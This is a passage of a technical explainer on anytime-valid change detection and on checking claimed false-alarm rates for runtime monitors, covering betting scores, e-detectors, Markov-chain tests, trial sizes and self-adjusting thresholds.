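| Correct | 0.0444 | 2 | 2.91 | 0.911 | 0.0444 × 2.91 + 0.9556 × 0.911 = 1 |

The expected score, which used to grow by 72% per frame, now stays at 1, and the probability of ever reaching 100 is again at most 1%. The new alarm takes 12 errors in a row to set off, up from five, because it allows for errors that come in clusters.

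The bets don't affect the 1% limit, but they determine how fast the alarm detects a change. Suppose the probability of an error after a correct frame rises from 0.0444 to 0.2, while the probability after an error stays at 0.6. One third of all frames are then errors. With the bets in the table, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.038 per frame, so it takes about 120 frames to reach ln 100. The bets after errors slow this growth because the error probability after an error hasn't changed. With no bet after an error and L = 3.66 after a correct frame, the logarithm grows by an average of 0.106 per frame and the alarm takes about 44 frames, or 2.2 seconds.

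A designer who doesn't want to track the previous frame could use m = 0.6 throughout. This is valid because the error probability never exceeds 0.6, but the alarm then detects very little. In the shifted example, the error probability is either 0.2 or 0.6, which is still within the limit, so the alarm has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding even though the error rate has more than tripled. The alarm can still detect a total failure of the network, in which every frame is wrong, and with L = 1 it does so after 14 frames.

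### Conditional limits and verified averages

The engineer has to state and justify a limit for every situation the system can reach, but verification often gives only an average, such as an error rate of 10% over all test frames.

The difference matters when a hidden condition lasts for a whole drive. Suppose the network misjudges 5% of frames in dry weather and 20% in rain, and it rains on one third of drives. Errors are independent within a drive, and the overall error rate is 10%. After a single error, the probability of rain rises from one third to two thirds, so the probability of an error on the next frame rises from 10% to 15%. With m = 0.1 and L = 2, the score grows during rain and typically reaches 100 after about 170 frames. The alarm therefore sounds on almost every long rainy drive, which is about a third of all long drives, even though the overall error rate is still the verified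 10%.

*Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves that, in general, the score is not a supermartingale if the overall mean is within the limit but the mean under some hidden condition exceeds it. The paper's remedy is to condition on the hidden variable, here by setting m = 0.05 in dry weather and 0.2 in rain. If the alarm can't detect rain, m = 0.2 is safe. The alarm could also recalculate the probability of rain after each frame and use the resulting mean as m, but this relies on an assumption about how often it rains.

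An average is enough when each unit of data is large enough to be independent of the previous one. Suppose verification shows that a car fails to stop in time on at most 1% of runs, and that runs are independent. The probability of failure given all earlier runs is then also at most 1%, so the engineer can set m = 0.01 and record one value per run. If the failure rate rises to 10%, the best bet takes about 32 runs to reach a score of 100. Weather shared between runs would undermine this argument too, because the runs would no longer be independent.

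Estimating a conditional limit also takes more data than estimating an average. In the two-state example, a recording of 1,000 frames contains only about 100 that follow an error. For each limit to have a 0.5% chance of being too low, the engineer would need to set the limits at about 0.73 after an error and 0.062 after a correct frame. The total false-alarm probability is then at most about 2%, and the delay in the shifted example rises from 44 to about 65 frames.

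Small errors in m matter more the longer the alarm runs. If m is too low by at most ε and the bets never exceed L, the expected score grows by a factor of at most 1 + Lε per frame. The false-alarm probability over N frames is therefore at most α(1 + Lε)ᴺ. With α = 0.01, L = 2 and ε = 0.005, this bound is about 4% for a run of 140 frames, but for an hour of driving it exceeds 1 and is no longer useful.

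### When verification covers every state

Some verification methods, such as the supermartingale certificate, provide a limit for every state. The certificate is a function of the system's state whose expected value must fall by a stated amount at each step. Engineers prove that it does for a model of the system, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this still holds for the real system.

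In their simplest example, a robot moves 0.01 units towards its target at each step or slips back by the same distance. The certificate is the distance to the target, which has to fall by at least 0.005 per step on average. The probability of a slip must therefore be at most 0.25 in every position, so the test is the product above with X = 1 for a slip and m = 0.25. A slope halfway along the route raises the slip probability above this limit. The probability that the alarm sounds before the first violation is at most α, however long the robot runs.

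Giacobbe and colleagues set α = 0.05 and compared ways of choosing the bets. In a simulated building whose heating had deteriorated by 8%, the certificate failed in about a quarter of observations but held on average along the trajectory. The alarm detected this fault in none of 50 runs when the bets depended equally on all past data, but in all 50, with a median delay of 3,043 observations, when they depended mostly on data from similar states. Small violations can be hard to detect even when they persist. When another controller lost 5% of its feedback, none of the three betting methods detected the fault in more than 19 of 50 runs. With a 20% loss, all three detected it in every run.

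A second approach starts from a model with ranges instead of exact probabilities. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) allows a set of possible distributions for the next state after every history. The real system may use any of them at any time, so it need not be a Markov chain. In the main example, a robot on a line of 13 cells tries to move left or right. According to the model, it succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. An unmodelled wind then raises the probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left.

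X is 1 when the robot ends up going right. The limit m is 0.85 if the robot tried to go right and 0.35 if it tried to go left. The real probabilities that X = 1 are 0.95 and 0.45. The limit depends on the control action, so changing how often the robot goes left doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee.

Kurečka and colleagues used α = 0.05 and a robot that tried to go left 90% of the time. The best possible bets, chosen with the wind known in advance, would take about 130 steps to raise an alarm. An alarm that learned a separate bet for each transition took about 2,100 steps, because it had to learn the effect of the same wind separately in every cell. One that used each cell's position to share what it learned across cells took about 350.

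A third alarm used only the probability of each outcome under the model, and took about 1,200 steps to go off. It failed completely when the robot chose left and right equally often, because the wind made unlikely outcomes more common for one action and less common for the other, and the two effects cancelled.

### Turning the test into a continuing alarm

A single score shrinks while nothing changes, so a long-running alarm should start a new copy at every frame. Let Mₛ(t) be the score at frame t of the copy that started with frame s, and let R(t) be the sum of all copies. The alarm sounds when R reaches A. If all copies use the same factor F(t) at frame t, the alarm needs to store only one number:

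R(t) = [R(t−1) + 1] · F(t), with R(0) = 0.

The average run length is then at least A. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a short proof that doesn't assume independence. Let τ be the frame at which the alarm sounds when nothing has changed.

1. If the alarm might never sound, the average run length is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise the sum R(τ) is at least A.
2. Copy s contributes to this sum only if the alarm is still silent when frame s arrives. The data before frame s settle whether it is.
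3. Given those data, the expected value of copy s when the alarm sounds is at most 1.
4. The expected contribution of copy s is therefore at most P(τ ≥ s), the probability that the alarm has not sounded before frame s.
5. Adding P(τ ≥ s) over all s gives E[τ], the average run length. So A ≤ E[R(τ)] ≤ E[τ].

The third step requires each restarted copy to be valid given everything that happened before it started, not just on average over possible pasts. The product of bets meets this requirement because its limit m(t) holds after every possible past.

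By the same argument, the probability of a false alarm in the first n frames is at most n/A, as with Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's detectors. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) includes this bound in its version of the proof. With A = 10,000, the repaired two-state alarm has an average run length of at least 500 seconds, whereas the unrepaired CUSUM version averaged at most 75 seconds. With the better bets, the leading term of the detection delay for the shift described above is 87 frames, or 4.4 seconds.

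The limit has to hold at every step, even when the engineer thinks of it as a long-run average. Shin and colleagues applied their method to the scoring margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They treated a mean margin of −1 point or lower as normal and required an average run length of at least 1,000 games. The method signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. But the guarantee applies only if the expected margin in every game before the improvement, given the earlier results, is −1 or lower. A season average of −1 doesn't ensure this, because the expected margin may be higher against weak opponents.

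### Restarting confidence sequences

The alarms described so far need a stated limit for normal operation. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) avoids this by using confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated with each observation, such that with probability at least 1 − α they all contain the true value. Shekhar and Ramdas's alarm starts a new confidence sequence at every observation and sounds when no single value lies in the current intervals of all the sequences. They state an exact guarantee that the average run length is at least 1/α, even when observations are dependent.

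Their proof has a gap. They check that each new confidence sequence is valid on average, but the result they cite from Shin and colleagues requires each one to be valid given the data before it started. Suppose a machine flags every 100th frame, and the first flag is equally likely to be in any of the first 100 frames. Take a crude confidence sequence that excludes the true value if its first frame has a flag and otherwise excludes nothing. It is valid on average with α = 0.01, because any given frame has a 1% probability of being flagged. But the alarm sounds at the first flag, so the average run length is 50.5 instead of 100.

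This example is the worst case. If each confidence sequence is valid on average, the probability of an alarm within n frames is at most nα, so the average run length is at least about 1/(2α). Confidence sequences built from bets on a conditional mean are valid given the past, so they keep the full guarantee of 1/α. For their results on detection delay, Shekhar and Ramdas assume that the observations after the change are independent.

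### Large-sample tests and the limits of better statistics

*Near-Optimal, Near-Calibrated, Non-Parametric Sequential Tests* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lindon, 2022) presents a test that doesn't require bounded data. After a burn-in period, the test monitors a statistic based on the squared sum of the observations. Its false-alarm probability approaches α as the burn-in gets longer, so the guarantee is asymptotic. The paper applies the test to quality control of Netflix's app.

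The test allows some dependence between observations, but not ordinary autocorrelation. Its null hypothesis is that, given the past, each observation has the same mean and a variance that settles near 1 after rescaling. For image scores with φ = 0.9, the mean of the next score depends on the last one, so this hypothesis is false even when nothing has changed. The test suits prediction errors better. A long burn-in is also impractical for a run of only 140 frames.

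Clerico (2026), in *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses*, proves that if the hypothesis is a limit on the conditional mean, then for every e-process there is a product of one-step bets that is at least as large at every moment, whatever the data. An e-process is a nonnegative score whose expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1 whenever one stops, and the class is wider than test supermartingales. An alarm based on the product therefore never sounds later than one based on the e-process with the same threshold. The result is exact and covers limits on several means at once, but it doesn't identify the best bets. Kurečka and colleagues prove a similar result for their models.

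Clerico notes that test supermartingales cannot detect departures from exchangeability, although other e-processes can. Conformal test martingales avoid this limitation by betting only on p-values and ignoring the rest of the data.

### Tests for Markov chains

Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, calculate how fast any valid test can be for finite Markov chains that can get from every state to every other and are not periodic. The null hypothesis is that the chain's unknown transition probabilities lie in a stated set. Their test keeps the false-alarm probability at or below any chosen α, but its detection time is the best possible only in the limit as α approaches zero.

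The shortest possible average detection time is about ln(1/α)/D, where D measures how far the real transition probabilities are from the closest ones in the stated set, with each state weighted by how often the system visits it. In the shifted two-state example, D is 0.106, which gives 44 frames for α = 0.01. The average detection time of the better bets had the same leading term, so knowing that the errors form a Markov chain would not make the alarm noticeably faster.

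In an appendix, Saha and Ramdas describe an alarm for two-state chains that works without being given the probabilities 0.6 and 0.0444. It tests whether any fixed pair of probabilities could explain the whole stream.

1. For each starting frame, predict every later frame from the transitions counted since that start.
2. For each candidate pair, divide the predicted probability of what happened by the probability under that pair, and multiply these ratios over time. Average the product with 1.
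3. Add up the results for all starting frames.
4. Sound the alarm when the smallest of these sums, over all candidate pairs, reaches A.

If nothing has changed, the true pair is one of the candidates, so the smallest sum can't exceed the true pair's sum. The true pair's sum satisfies the run-length proof, so the average run length is at least A. This guarantee is exact, but it requires a first-order chain with exactly two states, whose transition probabilities stay constant and are at least a stated distance from 0 and 1.

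Because of the averaging in the second step, each starting frame contributes at least one half, so the alarm always sounds by frame 2A, even if nothing changes. With A = 10,000, that takes less than 17 minutes. Leaving out the averaging removes this forced alarm without affecting the run-length guarantee, but Saha and Ramdas use the averaging to prove their result on the average delay.

For the shift in the two-state example, the leading term of the delay is again 87 frames, provided the change comes late enough for the alarm to have learned the old behaviour. Actual delays can be much longer. In one of their simulations with independent yes-or-no data and A = 100,000, a simplified version of the alarm had a median delay of 314 observations, while the leading term was 132. The full version also must store transition counts for every starting frame, or 72,000 sets after an hour of video, although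 it can drop some of them if lower sensitivity is acceptable.

### From a few states to camera frames

A camera frame contains far too many values to serve as a state in these tests. Engineers could reduce it to a few variables, such as distance in 20 ranges, speed in 10 ranges, five kinds of weather, and whether the last frame was an error. Even this gives 2,000 states and about 4 million possible transitions, while an hour of video contains only 72,000 frames.

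The categories usually don't form a Markov chain either. A car at 100 km/h takes three or four frames to cross a 5-metre distance range. How long it has been in the range therefore helps predict when it will leave, but a first-order chain doesn't account for this. The exact guarantees of Sethi and colleagues and of Saha and Ramdas would no longer apply.

The betting test doesn't require a Markov chain and would need at most 2,000 limits, one for each category. But each limit must cover every history that can lead to its category, including conditions the alarm can't measure. If a dirty lens raises the network's error rate in light rain, the limit for light rain has to be set for a dirty lens. Using fewer categories makes the limits easier to estimate, but each limit has to cover worse cases, which brings the alarm closer to the one with m = 0.6, which can detect very little.

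## Checking a claimed false-alarm rate

An assessor who receives a shift alarm with a claimed false-alarm rate, such as 1%, should settle five questions before counting any alarms:

1. Does the 1% apply to a frame, a run or the alarm's whole lifetime?
2. Does the proof rely on the marginal null or the conditional null?
3. Which units does it assume to be exchangeable: frames, runs, days or vehicles?
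4. Did the reference data and the test data come from the same controller?
5. Did the developers tune any settings on the data they used to report the rate?

### What the claim covers

For the braking car, which has 140 frames per run, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means an average of 1.4 flagged frames per run. A rate of 1% per run means about five false alarms in an hour of back-to-back runs. A rate of 1% over a car's lifetime means that 99 cars in 100 never have a false alarm.

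Converting a false-alarm limit per time interval into a limit per sample requires knowing how correlated the samples are. Dunik and Orejas (2024), in *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, give an example from aviation, where a satellite navigation receiver checks its own position during a landing approach. The probability of a false alert from the vertical check must be at most 4 in a million per 15 seconds. If the receiver took one independent sample per second, a designer would divide this limit by 15. Because the errors stay correlated for about 100 seconds, engineers commonly treat the 15 seconds as a single sample and don't divide. Dunik and Orejas calculate that the right divisor is about 3, so the common method allows roughly three times as many false alerts as the limit permits. Milner, Pervan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Integrity and Continuity over Time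 in Advanced RAIM*, call this divisor the number of effective samples and give a method for bounding it.

If monitoring restarts after each alarm, the average run length describes only the wait for the first false alarm. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) suggests limiting the expected number of false alarms to a rate λ times the expected operating time, no matter when the operator decides to stop. With λ = 1/10,000 per frame, the tenth false alarm comes after at least 100,000 frames on average.

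The null matters most for alarms that accumulate evidence. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) states that its alarm's p-values have not been proved valid given the past, because the alarm reuses one fixed reference set. The paper therefore presents its false-alarm rate as a measurement on 50 unchanged streams. An assessor should also treat the rate as a measurement. Even 50 independent streams without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8% per stream.

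A proof for whole runs also has to match the procedure actually used. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses the peak procedure for its robot monitor, but averages the thresholds from 32 random splits of the reference runs. The exact proof covers only a single threshold, so it doesn't apply to this average.

Differences between reference and test conditions can raise the false-alarm rate even if the calibration was correct. *RESCUE* (2026) tested a robot monitor with a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms on validation data. The rate was 7.25% on new data and 9.68% in a condition with weakened execution. For the 7.25% condition, the paper also calculated that stopping the robot at an alarm is worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate is at most 1.01%, so even the intended 5% would have been too high.

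Tuning on the test data makes the reported rate too low. Suppose developers try 20 settings on the same 108 runs, and each setting has a true false-alarm probability of 3% per run. Any one setting has a 3.7% chance of producing no false alarms. If the settings behave independently, there is a 53% chance that at least one produces none, and the developers will probably report that one. Similar settings tend to raise false alarms on the same runs, so the bias is usually smaller, but only new runs can remove it.

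### How much evidence a trial gives

If each run has probability p of a false alarm, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Some of Cai and Koutsoukos's settings raised no false alarm in 108 unchanged runs, which gives an upper limit of 2.7%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the approximation 3/n to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and for 108 runs it gives 2.8%.

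Luo and colleagues got two false alarms in 300 trials, which puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 2.1%. This result is compatible with the stated 1% but doesn't confirm it. The table shows how many independent runs it takes to confirm a rate with 95% confidence.

| False alarms in the trial | Runs to confirm 5% | Runs to confirm 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

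These limits are one-sided. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) uses two-sided 95% intervals, which leave a 2.5% chance of error on each side. With those intervals, the upper limit for the 108 runs is 3.4%, and confirming a rate of 1% or less takes 368 runs without an alarm.

The assessor has to choose the number of runs in advance. An alarm whose true rate is exactly 1% has a 5% chance of being approved in a trial fixed at 299 runs. That chance rises to 9% if the assessor extends the trial to 473 runs after one false alarm and to 628 after a second. A short trial can also reject a good alarm. An alarm with a true rate of 0.2% has a 55% chance of producing no false alarms in 299 runs, but an 87% chance of producing at most two in 628.

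A similar calculation works for an average run length if false alarms arrive at a constant rate. Confirming an average of 100 hours takes about 300 hours without a false alarm.

### Why frames can't stand in for runs

The 108 runs contain 15,120 frames. If the frames were independent, the absence of alarms would imply that at most 0.02% of frames are flagged. But if low sun occurs in 2.7% of runs and causes every frame in them to be flagged, the share of flagged frames is 2.7%, and a trial of 108 runs still has about a 5% chance of including no such run.

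Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the same mistake with ten measurements on each of two rats. Treating them as 20 independent values gives a p-value of 0.00000027 for a difference from the population mean. The correct analysis uses one average per rat and gives 0.29. More measurements on the same two rats would not add independent values, just as more frames from the same runs don't.

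Runs on the same day or with the same vehicle are not fully independent either. If there are m runs a day, and the correlation between false alarms in runs on the same day is ρ, then n runs are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 300 runs spread over ten days and ρ = 0.1, this is 77 runs. If none of them has a false alarm, the upper limit is 3.8% instead of 1.0%.

A trial without alarms can't be used to estimate ρ. Parker and colleagues divide the sample size by a similar factor, but the result is undefined when there are no events. In that case, they use the full sample size and require a statistical review before publication. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026), which tests alarms on particle-physics data, resamples whole runs because measurements within a run are correlated. Resampling doesn't solve the problem, because if no run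 contains an alarm, every resample also has a rate of zero.

The assessor can instead estimate the correlation from the runs' peak scores, which vary even when no alarm sounds. A more cautious option is to count days rather than runs. Ten independent days without an alarm show only, with 95% confidence, that at most 26% of days have one. Even 300 runs with one car provide no evidence about how much cars differ.

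### Tests without a shift

An assessor with access to the software can run it on data in which nothing has changed. Four tests, in this order, help locate the cause of any excess alarms:

1. Feed the alarm independent random scores. Too many alarms point to an error in the code or the threshold.
2. Feed it recorded scores in random order, which preserves their distribution but removes their dependence on time.
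3. Feed it the same scores in their original order. If the excess appears only now, the cause is autocorrelation or a slow change in the recording.
4. Run the complete system in closed loop, including whatever action the alarm triggers.

Simulations with a correct model can expose a false claim. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) found that a sequential test with a nominal 5% limit raised false alarms in 8.5% of 200 such simulations. The test used a level of 5% at the first look, 2.5% at the second, 1.7% at the third and so on. The first two levels already add up to 7.5%, so an assessor could have found the mistake by adding up the levels.

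Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show why the later tests are necessary. They studied a forecasting system that adapts as it runs and uses a conformal martingale with a nominal 5% false-alarm limit to decide when to adapt faster. On independent scores, the alarm sounded in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data, which may contain real shifts, it sounded in all 135 runs. Han and Qu then fed the complete system simulated data without drift, and the alarm still sounded in all 60 runs.

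In a follow-up, Han and colleagues traced these simulated false alarms to the system's estimate of the noise level, which was still settling when monitoring began. A warm-up of 2,000 steps instead of 500 eliminated them. On the real data, fixing the noise estimate made no difference, but testing only every 96th score reduced the share of tests with an alarm from 63–67% to 3–4%. Testing fewer scores also leaves fewer chances for an alarm, so this comparison suggests, but does not prove, that dependence between scores was a cause.

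Checking a false-alarm rate requires running the alarm, because a test for autocorrelation doesn't measure how often the alarm sounds. When Han and colleagues started the noise estimate at its true value, the alarm sounded in only 2 of 60 runs, even though a portmanteau test found significant autocorrelation in 58.

The fourth test includes the response to an alarm because that response can change the data the detector later receives. In Han and Qu's system, repeated alarms kept the forecaster adapting aggressively, and at one point the forecaster's error was 12 times what it would have been without the alarm.

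Closed-loop simulations should last as long as real operation. If the simulator resets the alarm every seven seconds, the results don't support a false-alarm limit for an hour of driving. The assessor should also repeat the simulations at every controller gain the operator may use, and check that the simulated scores have the same autocorrelation as recorded ones.

Rare but permitted conditions need their own runs. If low sun occurs in 1% of runs, a random sample of 299 runs has a 5% chance of including no low-sun runs. If another 59 runs, all in low sun, produced no alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm probability in that condition would be 5%. Low sun would then add at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate.

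### Signs of dependence in an alarm log

Sometimes the assessor has only a log of past alarms. Three patterns suggest that dependence is causing false alarms.

**Clusters.** Suppose a log contains 20 false alarms in 100 hours. If they occurred independently, they would fall in about 18 different hours. If they fall in only five, something that lasts for minutes or hours is probably causing them. An alarm that keeps signalling until someone resets it should count once.

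Alarms that mostly sound in the same phase of a manoeuvre, such as the last second of braking, indicate that scores change during the run in a way the threshold doesn't allow for. A CUSUM starts at zero and rarely sounds in the first few frames, so the right baseline is its alarm times on shuffled scores rather than an even spread.

If frames are independent and the average run length in frames stays the same, doubling the frame rate doubles the number of false alarms per hour. A larger increase suggests dependence. The assessor can check this by deleting every second frame from a recording and rerunning the test. With independent frames, the time between false alarms would double. For the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 and scores with φ = 0.2, that time rises from about 10 seconds to about 66.

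A high average rate without these patterns usually has another cause. Kotla (2026), in *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring*, tried to predict loss of tyre grip from data recorded at the 2023 Italian Grand Prix. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the reference errors should have flagged about 5% of samples but flagged 23.4%. Kotla found autocorrelation for all 19 drivers and named it as a plausible cause. But, as with the Shewhart chart, autocorrelation mainly makes flags cluster and hardly changes the average share of samples flagged. A likelier cause is that Kotla fitted the model and set the threshold on the same half of the race. A model's errors are usually smaller on its training data, so the threshold was probably too low.

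### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some monitors move their own threshold to keep the alarm rate on target. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced such a rule for prediction intervals, and Jadhav and colleagues' robot monitor uses a version of it. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simple form. Let q be the threshold, α the target share of frames with an alarm and η the step size. Let e be 1 if a frame sets off the alarm and 0 if it doesn't. After each frame,

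q(t+1) = q(t) + η[e(t) − α].

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the steps are the same as in Jadhav and colleagues' monitor, up 0.045 after an alarm and down 0.005 otherwise. Adding up these changes over T frames and dividing by ηT gives

(share of frames with an alarm) − α = [q(T+1) − q(1)] / (ηT).

If the threshold stays within a range of 4 units, the share after 10,000 frames is within 0.8 percentage points of 10%. The derivation uses no probabilities, so the result holds for any autocorrelation and any controller.

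The alarm rate also settles at 10% when the system is faulty. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a fault suddenly raises them by 3. The threshold eventually rises by 3 too, which takes 3/0.05 = 60 extra alarms. The alarm rate then returns to 10%, although the fault remains.

A slow fault is harder to notice. If it raises the scores by c per frame, the threshold must also rise by c per frame, so the alarm rate settles at α + c/η. For c = 0.0005, this is 11% instead of 10%, even though the scores rise by 36 standard deviations in an hour at 20 frames a second. The threshold can no longer keep up once c reaches η(1 − α), here 0.045 per frame, and the alarm then sounds at almost every frame.

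The long-run average therefore doesn't limit the probability of a false alarm in the next frame or in a given run, and it includes correct alarms as well as false ones. An alarm that ignores the data and sounds at every tenth frame also has an average of exactly 10%. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which describes a self-adjusting monitor for pedestrian sensors, accordingly calls its finite-sample limit an "idealised target".

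Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that keeping the total number of alarms near its expected value can conflict with giving each frame the correct alarm probability. If a perfectly calibrated alarm has a 10% chance of sounding at each of 10,000 independent frames, the total has an expected value of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30. A rule that forces the total closer to 1,000 has to compensate for chance by making later alarms more or less likely. They also show that a looser rule, which permits deviations of order √T over T frames, can avoid this distortion up to a constant factor.

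An unusually steady alarm rate is a sign of self-adjustment. In Atarmla's simulations with independent noise, the share of alarms in windows of 800 frames had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.06 for independent alarms. The difference matters if engineers use a second alarm to monitor the rate. When a drift added 1.2 percentage points, limits based on the smaller standard deviation detected it in all 40 runs, while limits based on independent alarms detected it in none.

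No method can detect every fault if the monitor must tolerate ordinary drift. Suppose the monitor must accept drifts of up to v per frame in either direction. A fault that adds 2v per frame during an ordinary drift of −v produces the same data as an ordinary drift of +v, so no method can distinguish the two from the data.

Other slow faults show up in how the threshold moves, so the assessor should ask for its full history and for a fixed limit on how far it may move before engineers investigate. A frozen copy of the original model can also help. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the adapting forecaster adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, while the frozen model's errors stayed high.
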